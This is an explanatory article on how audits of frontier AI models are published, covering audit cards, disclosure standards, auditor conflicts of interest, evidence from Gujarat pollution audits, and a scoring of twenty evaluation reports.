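# Publishing AI audits: what is disclosed about the reasoning, the evaluators and their conflicts of interest

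## What an AI audit is and what its report can disclose

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the practices of the company that built it (the developer), that ends in a reported judgement. Auditors base that judgement on evaluations, which are single tests or studies, such as a benchmark of several hundred questions or a week in which specialists try to get a chatbot to give harmful instructions. Academics and interest groups have audited algorithms for years, but audits of frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, are much newer. The public often sees their results as a few sentences in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

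The term "AI audit" has no settled meaning. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found people using "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) interchangeably. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reserves "audit" for systematic testing by an organisation, as opposed to ad hoc probing by individuals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing more strictly, as verifying a developer's safety claims and measuring its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, by that definition, did not yet exist, although they counted at least one recent review as an early example of its lowest level.

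### From the choice of auditor to the published report

In a voluntary audit, one that no law requires, the developer normally picks the auditor. The auditors can report how the developer found them, what criteria it applied and whether it considered anyone else. They can also leave all of this out, and the developer can leave the auditors unnamed. Brundage and colleagues found system cards that mention outside testers only in the abstract, and observed that Google DeepMind frequently refers to third-party testing without naming who did it. The experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that people in the field judge evaluators mainly by their reputation and earlier work, which readers cannot look up without a name.

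The two sides then agree terms of engagement, which set the auditor's scope, access, pay, duties of confidentiality and right to publish. They almost always do this in a confidential contract negotiated case by case, according to Brundage and colleagues, so readers of the report usually cannot tell which questions the contract ruled out or whether the auditor was free to publish an unfavourable result. OpenAI, however, has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for testing before release. The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025 by the non-profit evaluator METR, the research institute RAND and six other organisations, has also issued a standard in which it asks evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, what limits they faced on access and what constraints they accepted on publication.

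An audit also depends on the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and study its outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before it answers. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its internal activity. Auditors may also ask for training data, company documents, or a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. As of January 2026, most outside testers had black-box access, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. Tight limits on the number of queries could slow them further, and some providers switched to weaker models at busy times without notice. A report can disclose the type of access, the number of days and the computing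 budget in one line, and readers need this information to tell a thorough search from a hurried one.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps of testing for outside evaluators. NAAIMES is an international network of government institutes with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Evaluators first decide why they are testing and define the exact ability they want to measure. They then choose suitable tests, write a protocol covering the items, wording and scoring, and work on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs at the level relevant to their question. Poor elicitation can make a model look weaker than it is, and adjustments that fit the test items too closely can also distort the result. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record each change, why they made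 it and how it affected the score. A report can include this full record or only the final score.

The auditors write a draft report, and the developer reads it. Brundage and colleagues defend this step as fair because it lets the developer correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditors missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. They want the developer's responses documented and, where appropriate, included in the final record along with how the auditors handled them. They suggest arbitration for any remaining disputes. If the report omits this exchange, readers cannot tell whether the auditors softened a conclusion in response to the developer's objections.

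An audit can be published as several documents for different readers. Brundage and colleagues propose that the developer's board and senior executives, and in some cases a regulator, receive the full report, which covers the audit's scope and exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reservations, reasoning, and recommendations. Other staff and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public gets a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Outsiders may learn from it that redactions exist, roughly what they cover and who asked for them, or they may see no sign that anything is missing.

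### Who carries out the audit

How much of this a reader can expect to learn depends a good deal on the kind of auditor. Bogen suggests asking who decides which systems to examine, what to ask about them, and which findings to disclose.

When a developer audits itself, it controls the whole audit, and the public sees only what it decides to release. Its staff have the best access, and their records can help later investigators. Some companies call their internal audit department independent, but Brundage and colleagues do not accept that label.

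A hired outside evaluator works within limits that the developer has agreed to. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, says such work is meant to confirm evaluations or safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement expertise. The evaluator may see unreleased models and internal documents, but must usually agree to keep them confidential.

An outside auditor who works without the developer's cooperation can choose any question and publish every prompt and answer. Academic researchers test products this way once they are on sale, and groups such as SaferAI grade companies on their published safety policies. These auditors see little of what happens inside the company. Those who probe a product for dangerous behaviour may also breach its terms of service and lose their accounts.

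Government bodies are harder to classify. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, with deeper access than most private evaluators get, but the developers took part voluntarily. Governments publish little about these tests, though UK AISI publishes more than most. As a rough rule, then, auditors with more access are less free to describe what they see.

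### The audit card

In April 2025 Staufer and colleagues proposed the audit card, a template for recording this context. They drew it from 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with experts. It can be a separate document or extra passages in a system card. Its three principles (justifications, assumptions and limitations) apply to every part of an audit, and its six features cover particular facts about the audit.

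Suppose that auditors give a model ten dangerous tasks, each a step in breaking into a company's computer network, and the model fails nine. Full and empty entries for this invented audit might look like this:

| Heading | What it covers | A full entry | An empty entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications | Reasons for the methods and measures | "We chose network intrusion because the developer's own policy lists it as a severe risk." | "We used a range of relevant tasks." |
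| Assumptions | Premises that link the test to the world | "We assume an attacker with a student's skills and no inside help." | "The tasks reflect real threats." |
| Limitations | What the evidence cannot support | "Ten tasks are too few to rank this model against others." | "All testing has limitations." |
| Who | Auditors' expertise and background | "Four testers, two with ten years in network security." | "External experts took part." |
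| What | Scope, goal, version, and what would make the result obsolete | "The version of 3 March, with web access. Any further training voids the result." | "We tested the latest model." |
| How | Set-up, and how to read the scores | "Three attempts per task. Success means reaching the target file without help." | "We ran a standard test suite." |
| Access | Type of access, time, computing power, money | "Black-box access, filters on, twelve working days." | "The developer gave us access." |
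| Integrity | Selection, pay, contract terms, conflicts of interest | "The developer chose us and paid a fixed fee. It could not veto publication." | "We are an independent organisation." |
| Review | Checks on the work, and a route for corrections | "Two outside specialists read the draft. Send corrections to this address." | "The report went through review." |

The empty entries could all be true. Admitting a gap, however, counts as disclosure, so auditors who state that nobody reviewed their work and explain why have filled in the entry. Readers can learn little from the card about whether the auditors tested well or told the truth. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will struggle to verify what auditors disclose, and that small teams may not have time to fill in the card. They allow redactions and let auditors describe their backgrounds as a group instead of individually.

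Assumptions were a central argument in 23 of the 25 earlier papers, while 14 of the papers did not mention integrity. Integrity also had the lowest average of these headings when Staufer and colleagues scored twenty published reports.

### The Canadian minimum list

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, has since put forward a shorter piece, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The institute presents it on its home page as its first blog post, dated 8 July 2026. The piece names no individual author, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) credits the institute with writing it, as one of a series by members of NAAIMES.

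Under the Canadian minimum, evaluators should state the intent of the measurement and the contexts it applies to, outline the method, specify the model or system and its settings, describe caveats and limitations (including statistical uncertainty), and disclose any potential conflicts of interest. Most of these items have a counterpart on the audit card, with intent and specifications under "what", the method under "how", caveats under limitations, and conflicts under integrity. The Canadian minimum does not cover the auditors' expertise, the access and time they had, how the developer selected them, or any review of their work.

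The institute is more exact about statistics than the card. It wants almost every result to come with a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect from repeating the test with similar questions. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may not be better. The institute also advises evaluators to withhold safety-critical datasets, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that could leak into the training data of later models. How much detail to share depends on whether the audience is the public, a trusted body such as a government, or the developer.

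### One result under different conditions

"The model failed 9 of 10 dangerous tasks" is less reassuring than it sounds, because ten tasks are very few. With one success in ten, the Wilson interval, a standard formula that reproduces the Canadian figures, puts the model's true success rate between about 2% and 40%. The result also leaves out the conditions of the test.

If the auditors had only three days, tried one wording of each prompt and gave the model one attempt per task, nine failed tasks would show that a hurried tester did not get far. A patient attacker might do better. If the auditors spent six weeks refining their prompts and gave the model a hundred attempts per task, failure on the same nine tasks would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill.

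An audit's result also depends on which version of the model the auditors tested. If they tested the model as it stood in March, and the developer released it in May after further training and with a web browser attached, the result describes a model that no customer uses. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) makes the related point that people use AI as complete applications, with document retrieval, guardrails and tools added to the model, and that this changes how evaluators should test it.

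The meaning of a failure depends on whether the model's safeguards were on. With the filters on, the nine failures may be refusals, which show only that the filters stopped these auditors. The model may still be able to do the tasks for someone who gets around the filters or steals the weights. If the auditors tested a helpful-only version, nine failures suggest that the model lacks the ability. If the filters were on during the single success, it shows a gap in them that a customer might also find. Otherwise, it shows an ability that the filters will have to block.

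Who paid for the audit affects whether the public would have heard about a count of four, though it doesn't change the count of nine. A developer that pays the auditor, picks it from several candidates and can block publication may release only the good results, even if every auditor does honest work. This worry mostly goes away if a foundation pays and the auditors have the right to publish whatever they find. A fixed fee from the developer and an irrevocable right to publish would also remove much of it. Even evaluators the developer doesn't pay may feel some pressure, since they need its goodwill to get access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues think this may discourage them from reporting unwelcome findings.

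## Reasons to publish and to withhold, and evidence from other kinds of audit

Sixteen AI companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to be open with the public about how they assess and manage the risks of their models. As quoted in Belfield (2025), *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, the commitments let companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies should still share this information with trusted actors, such as their home governments. The companies did not say in this passage who would decide whether the exception applies. In a voluntary audit the developer mostly decides, and much of the argument over audit documentation is about whether it should.

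### Checking the reasoning

An auditor who concludes that a model would give little help to someone building a biological weapon relies on test scores, a claim about what the test measures, an assumption about who might misuse the model, and a judgement about how much help is too much. Readers have to take all of this on trust if the auditor publishes only the conclusion. Publishing the scores and reasoning as well may allow a specialist to find a weakness without rerunning the tests.

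The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, has described the mistakes such a specialist might find. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out practices that member firms use or have considered, including a review in which outsiders follow the reasoning from test results to the decision to release a model. Typical flaws are treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none, citing only supportive data, arguing in a circle from untested premises, and assuming that attackers will not try something simple. A report can have all of these flaws even if its figures are correct. However, the Forum has in mind reviewers whom the developer engages, and it does not ask companies to publish the documents so that anyone could check the reasoning.

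Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that more people should be able to see what AI companies are doing. It gives the example of an analyst who could not tell whether OpenAI's o1-preview model met the company's own definition of "high risk". It also cites Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, two AI governance researchers, who argue that deliberative regulation is impossible if the public, and even many experts, do not know what companies are building.

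A company can publish its reasoning and still mislead people if the reasoning is one-sided. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Someone writing one starts with a conclusion to defend, so unwelcome evidence is easier to leave out. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* warns that publishing only safety cases would leave readers with a worse understanding. It recommends risk reports, which compile the evidence on how much catastrophic risk a company poses now and in the near future.

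Publishing an audit's evidence can be dangerous. To show that a model can help with a pathogen, auditors may have to print the question, the answer and an expert's reasons for thinking the answer would work. The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar problem with safeguards, since a detailed description could help someone get around them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how they think attackers might use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and expect companies to publish less about some systems as criminals and states misuse them more.

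This is a good reason to withhold recipes, prompts and methods of attack, but a weak one for withholding the number of testers, the days they had, their fee, or their explanation of why a score of 40% counts as low risk. Brundage and colleagues similarly think it would often be inappropriate to publish the details of an audit's scope, but that readers need to know who carried out the assessment, when, why and how. Some cases are less clear. If auditors judged a model safe because it failed at one step in making a weapon, naming the step would tell an attacker which step to get help with elsewhere, but leaving it out would remove the main reason for the conclusion.

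### Who chose the auditor, and on what terms

A developer that picks its own evaluator can in effect pick the result, even if every candidate does honest work. Evaluators who need the money therefore have a reason to become known for leniency.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, gathered evidence on conflicts of interest from other kinds of audit. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and they are less likely to return to an emissions station that gave them a bad result. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Financial auditors did poorer work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them. However, another study found that the hope of selling further services did not affect the quality of experts' reports for companies facing a takeover.

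If the terms of engagement were published, the developer could still choose them, but readers could see its choices and allow for them. Readers would also need to know about audits whose results were never published. Raji and colleagues proposed a register of audits. If such a register listed each audit when it began, a developer could not withhold a bad result without readers being able to see that a report was missing. Published reports alone would not reveal this.

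Developers can refuse to have their audits published in full. An evaluator who insists on publishing everything may lose the job to someone less demanding, or the developer may let nobody in, in which case the public loses the audit as well as the documentation. Confidential audits can be worth having. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. Evaluators already feel pressure to accommodate developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it contested.

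Developers that do agree to publish may also be at a disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues worry about a market in which responsible companies pay for careful safety work while careless ones spend less money and make similar claims. Asking only volunteers to publish would add to the responsible companies' disadvantage. These problems arise when developers can choose whether to publish. If a law applied to every developer, none could avoid publishing by turning auditors away, and if all evaluators used the same terms of engagement, developers would have fewer lenient evaluators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues favour standard terms partly for that reason.

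### Putting names to the work

People who sign a report risk their reputations if it turns out to be wrong. If two named auditors write that a model cannot break into a hospital's network, and a student uses it to do so a month later, the next client can hold that against them.

Brundage and colleagues cite one study as evidence that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved results in financial auditing. They think signatures may suit AI audits too, partly because a respected lead auditor could otherwise lend their name to a project while a subcontractor did all the real work. It is uncertain how well the result would carry over, because the penalties differ. Regulators can fine financial auditors who break independence rules or bar them from the industry, and a signature shows regulators whom to punish, whereas an AI evaluator who signs a bad report mainly risks embarrassment.

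Publishing may expose small evaluators to expensive lawsuits. Auditors typically have far less money than the developers they examine, and Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that sues over honest findings because they hurt its products or its share price. Auditors who fear this may turn down the most dangerous systems, which most need an outside check. Negotiating redactions could also take someone away from testing models for a month, and evaluators have few staff to spare. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had 15 to 20.

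Brundage and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour for auditors and researchers who work in good faith and follow established practice. It would have to be narrow, because a broad one could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable if something went wrong. A safe harbour would not reduce the time spent writing and redacting reports, so a small evaluator would still need more money or a shorter form to fill in.

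### Work that others can use

When auditors publish their methods, others can use them, including governments. Raji and colleagues describe how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how error rates differed between groups of people. NIST began measuring those differences only after an outside audit called Gender Shades. Until then, it had missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be falsely identified.

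The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors who rerun a developer's evaluations often find subtle but important problems. The original testers may have set up the test incorrectly, used a scoring method with a hidden bias, or failed to notice that small changes in a prompt's wording alter the model's results. To repeat a test properly, assessors need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model.

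Developers object that such material contains trade secrets. The Forum says that assessors should get only the minimum information they need, and that the developer should protect its training data and model weights. It also warns that repeating an assessment exactly may be impossible if doing so would reveal sensitive techniques, intellectual property or infrastructure that the company cannot share securely. Even with full access, repeating an assessment takes time and computing power, and a model may answer the same question differently the second time.

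Secrecy about training methods and internal code is easy to defend on these grounds, but the case is weaker for the auditor's own scoring rules, which may reveal nothing about how the developer built the model. But evaluators have secrets too. Brundage and colleagues want other auditors who hold the unredacted report to be able to reproduce the main steps of an audit, except for techniques unique to the auditor. This exception protects the evaluator's livelihood and keeps a developer from preparing its model for the test.

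Companies can also use published work in their advertising. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Meanwhile, it faced legal actions in several places over how it had collected its photographs of faces. Raji and colleagues use the case to show that a company can publicise a favourable result on one question to distract from others that nobody audited.

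### The incentive not to look

A developer that must publish whatever its auditors find may prefer them to find less. It can narrow the audit, end it early, or discourage staff from putting their doubts in writing, and the auditors may go along with this. Brundage and colleagues point out that public reports of safety incidents can bring hostile press coverage, which gives developers a reason to obscure what happened and auditors a reason to soften their criticism.

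For this reason, developers may share some information more readily in private than in public. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), in an issue brief on information sharing, describes developers briefing a government agency about a new capability, a new kind of threat or the preliminary results of internal red-teaming. These briefings can be informal, and the two sides agree on what is useful to share. A company would be much less willing to publish a preliminary finding that might turn out to be wrong. The drawback is that the developer decides when to brief the agency.

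Auditors can reduce the incentive by settling the questions before anyone knows the answers. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, as scientists do with clinical trials. They also want each report to list what the auditors left out and why, whether because they lacked resources, the risk did not apply, or the developer denied access. Readers would then learn if nobody had tested the model for cyberattacks. Settling the questions in advance works less well if the developer negotiated them. It is hard to say how often developers avoid a test because they fear its result, since there is little record of tests that nobody ran.

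### A full report for some readers and a summary for the rest

Brundage and colleagues take most of these objections seriously and conclude that public transparency alone cannot be the basis for trust in frontier AI. Too many important details are legitimately confidential, and many of the others need expert interpretation. They also distrust companies that check their own work. They propose giving outside auditors deep access to confidential material and letting the public rely on the auditors' conclusions, much as investors rely on audited accounts.

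For this to work, the public has to know how much investigation lies behind a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can examine | What they may be able to detect | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through black-box access, with filters on or off, and a little internal information | Some honest mistakes about one system | Possible already |
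| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, records of decisions, interviews with staff | More mistakes, including some in how the company is run | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models with white-box access, and any other area of concern | Subtle mistakes and some deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, computing hardware and governance in full | Any deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

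They think every frontier developer should start at AAL-1, and that the companies with the most advanced models should soon move up to AAL-2. The level measures confidence in the conclusion, not the company's safety, so auditors could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards were terrible. A conclusion lapses when its assumptions stop being true, for instance because the developer has connected the model to new tools.

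Even an accurate conclusion can mislead if readers apply it too widely. A developer may run dozens of models, including research versions and versions for particular customers with weaker safeguards, and an audit of its best-known product provides little evidence about those. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of overgeneralization an abstraction error. They want auditors to list, in public findings as well as private ones, the assumptions that connect what they examined to the company as a whole.

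The scheme's weak point is that the auditors explain their conclusions in the full report, which the company's board sees but the public does not. If no regulator receives that report either, nobody outside the company and the audit team may be able to check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. The board has good reasons to want an honest audit, such as avoiding an expensive accident, but it also has an interest in selling the company's products.

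Brundage and colleagues suggest two safeguards. Arbitrators, or later a standard-setting body, would settle disputes over redaction. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor redo it with the same access. A finance study cited by Raji and colleagues gives some support for inspection. It found that auditors whom the US board could inspect did better work than those it could not, who were mostly abroad. Readers would still have to trust someone, but that would be a body that had seen the evidence and did not depend on the developer for work.

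Raji and colleagues trust the rules around audits more than the audits themselves. They compared thirteen audit schemes, from organic food to nursing homes. In six of the third-party schemes, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. By their classification, only one of these, California's verification of greenhouse gas emissions, requires public disclosure of the audit's contents. Regulators choose and pay the auditor in another four, and two of those require disclosure. Established audit schemes therefore commonly keep their findings from the public. But all six schemes with company-paid auditors require accreditation, and all ten give the auditor access to confidential information. AI developers who cite these schemes as a precedent for confidentiality should also say what would replace the accreditors.

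Raji and colleagues doubt that outside audits add much without such rules. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little with the findings, the audit may be indistinguishable in practice from an internal one. They would rather have a regulator or an accrediting body choose the auditor, or have a central fund pay.

The Frontier Model Forum leaves these choices to the developer. It wants assessors to document their methods clearly, report their results in full and be open about uncertainty, and it hopes for standardised reporting so that people can compare assessments by different organisations. It lists independent judgement among the marks of a good assessment but does not call for declarations of conflicts of interest, and a developer could follow its advice without publishing a report. This is consistent with the Forum's view of outside assessment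 as one of several ways for developers to build confidence in their safety claims.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and sends a report in a fixed format to the plant and the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm may audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

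*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants were paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system.

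The new system differed from the old one in four ways. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Staff from independent engineering colleges visited the plants unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fee also depended on accuracy: the half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system to see how honest their auditors were.

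Auditors working under the old system were not very honest. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of plants exceeded it in the repeat readings. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

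Under the new system this share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot fully explain the improvement. The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Some auditors kept cheating. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' readings for smoke particles still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

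The trial is strong evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the incentives change. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed, although non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They think the parts depend on one another. Without the repeat readings, for instance, a plant could pay its auditor on the side, and without random assignment, an auditor would still win business by being lenient. They also caution that the results may not hold in other industries.

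Auditors under both systems in the Gujarat trial filed the same kind of report to the same two readers, the plant and the regulator, so the trial did not test publication. It supports changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor, but it is not evidence for publishing AI audits, as people who cite it for that purpose assume.

The Gujarat study bears indirectly on how much documentation can achieve. The audit reports already contained pollution readings from each visit and a description of the plant and its equipment, and a careful reader of one false report might have found nothing wrong with it. Someone who collected several hundred might have noticed how many readings fell just under the limit. But this pattern can also have innocent explanations, since plants may clean up only as far as the law requires, or the regulator may have set the limit at a level plants can just meet. The researchers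 could rule these out only because they had a second set of measurements.

The most valuable thing to publish about an AI audit may therefore be whatever lets someone else repeat the test. Repeating a test is harder for an AI model than for a factory's emissions. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard measurement method, and a plant usually changes little in two weeks, whereas a developer may change or withdraw a model in that time. Changing who pays the auditors is also more complicated than it was in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of funding, but they found so little evidence on how well these work that they declined to recommend one.

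### When disclosure itself is the thing tested

In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advice. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't disclose it, possibly because people feel freer to act on a bias once they have admitted it. The volunteers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

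The experiment suggests that merely disclosing a conflict of interest in an audit report may not resolve the problem. A member of the public who learns that the developer paid the auditor cannot know how much to discount the conclusion, and the auditor may feel that the disclosure has dealt with the matter. The experiment is less relevant to publishing methods and evidence, because the volunteers could not examine the jar or look up the adviser's earlier estimates. Other specialists could examine the evidence in a well-documented audit and look up the auditor's earlier findings.

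Raji and colleagues report that a study of restaurants found that compliance notices did not reflect how safe the food was, and that inspectors spent so much effort on arguments about the notices' accuracy that they had less time for the hazards. A one-line verdict on an AI model could cause similar problems if developers focused on contesting its wording.

The other finding comes from companies' reports to investors about climate change. Companies in the same industry interpreted the US financial regulator's disclosure guidance very differently. Some published detailed figures on their emissions and energy use, some used stock phrases, and some did not mention climate change. The researchers who studied those reports recommended precise standards for each industry. AI evaluators who have only a general instruction to be transparent could be expected to differ just as widely.

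## Twenty evaluation reports scored for what they disclose

Staufer and colleagues applied their audit card to 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between October 2023 and February 2025. Thirteen came from developers and included system cards and technical papers by OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The other seven came from METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes. They scored every report under each of the card's nine headings, giving 2 points for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

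They scored only how thoroughly a report described the audit, and made no judgement about the testing itself. The average across all reports and headings was 0.86, slightly below the mark for minimal information. Adding up the individual scores gives these totals:

| Heading | Reports with no information | Minimal | Comprehensive | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications | 2 | 14 | 4 | 1.10 |
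| Assumptions | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Limitations | 2 | 10 | 8 | 1.30 |
| Who | 8 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| What (scope) | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1.25 |
| How | 0 | 17 | 3 | 1.15 |
| Access | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Integrity | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Review | 2 | 14 | 4 | 1.10 |

Staufer and colleagues give a slightly lower average for assumptions (0.56), and they give 1.25 for two government reports whose scores average 1.22, but these differences are too small to matter.

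Every report gave some information about what the auditors tested and how. Only 7 of the 20 gave any details of the auditors' resources, such as their level of access, computing power or time, and none gave comprehensive details. Twelve described the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background, which readers need to spot a likely bias.

Only three of the twenty reports disclosed anything about how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. All three were developers' own papers, one from Cohere and two from Google, and their disclosures mostly concerned the people who supplied human scores for comparison with the model. None of the seven outside reports scored a point for integrity.

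The average score for review overstates how much the reports disclosed about it, because that heading also covers summaries and definitions of terms. Only four reports mentioned whether anyone had checked the work before publication, and five told the public how to send corrections. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete, so readers of an old report have to guess whether later training has made it out of date.

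Scores could vary widely between reports from the same company. Google DeepMind's four documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, in order of release. Companies also differed widely in what they counted as a limitation. Cohere discussed weaknesses in its prompts, its tools and the reproducibility of its results, whereas OpenAI's card for o1 covered only gaps in what the testers had examined, such as classified information.

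### METR's report on o1

METR's September 2024 report on o1 received 1 point under seven of the nine headings and 0 under the other two, assumptions and integrity, for an average of 0.78 out of a possible 2. A few sentences on how OpenAI had selected METR, and on what terms, would probably have earned another point and raised the average to 0.89.

Meta's card for Llama 3 also averaged 0.78. It gave some information about Meta's assumptions and none about access, while METR's report did the reverse. A reader would learn more about how hard the testers tried from METR's report, but the averages don't reflect this. The average also weights every heading equally, although a missing contract term may matter more to a reader than a thin summary.

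### Why evaluators leave details out

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts for about half an hour each. They excluded two from the published analysis because those conversations were off the record and they could not confirm attributions in time. Of the remaining eight, four worked for third-party evaluators, one for a frontier developer and one for a government.

The interviewee at the developer said that details about auditors are missing because authors run short of time and because some believe a good technical description is enough to show the quality of the work. They also said that resources, including time, are hard to measure when an evaluation is chaotic. Three other interviewees described a conflict between the testers' schedule and the company's wish to release its model quickly, and four thought evaluators would welcome guidance on how long the work should take.

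Two interviewees pointed out that outside auditors can examine proprietary models only if developers let them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly describes independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a few valuable companies, which control the terms. An evaluator that depends on this goodwill may be reluctant to describe its contract publicly, even if the contract allows it.

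The expected audience matters too. Evaluators write mainly for technical readers, and two interviewees said that policymakers read the reports only at a high level because they lack time and technical knowledge. Specialists probably want the prompts and scoring rules more than the auditor's fee, and they may already know the auditor.

These explanations are plausible but come from very few people. The interview guide had researchers tell report writers that such details tended to be missing and then ask why, which invites people to come up with a reason. Interviewees are also unlikely to admit that they left something out because it was embarrassing.

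### How far the scores can be trusted

The three-point scale is so coarse that one sentence about access and a full page on it could both count as minimal, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring loses such detail. They also selected the reports for their focus on frontier systems rather than at random, and four of the 20 came from Google and three from METR. The "3 of 20" figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for the whole field.

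A bigger problem is that the sample mixes developers' own reports with outsiders'. When a company's employees run a test, readers already know who chose and paid them, so a missing entry on selection matters little. It matters more in an outside evaluator's report, because readers could not have guessed that information. Scored separately, the seven outside reports average 0.97 and the thirteen developers' reports 0.80. Most of that difference comes from two documents, by Mistral and DeepSeek, that received 2 points each. Without them, the developers' reports would average 0.91.

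These objections do not undermine the finding on integrity. Seventeen of the 20 reports scored zero, and the outside evaluators received no points, so a finer scale could hardly have changed the result. However, the sample is old, and developers have released several generations of models since.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their main model as of spring 2025. The indicators cover topics including training data, energy use and risk testing. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 89.4% of the indicators, and the companies could then respond.

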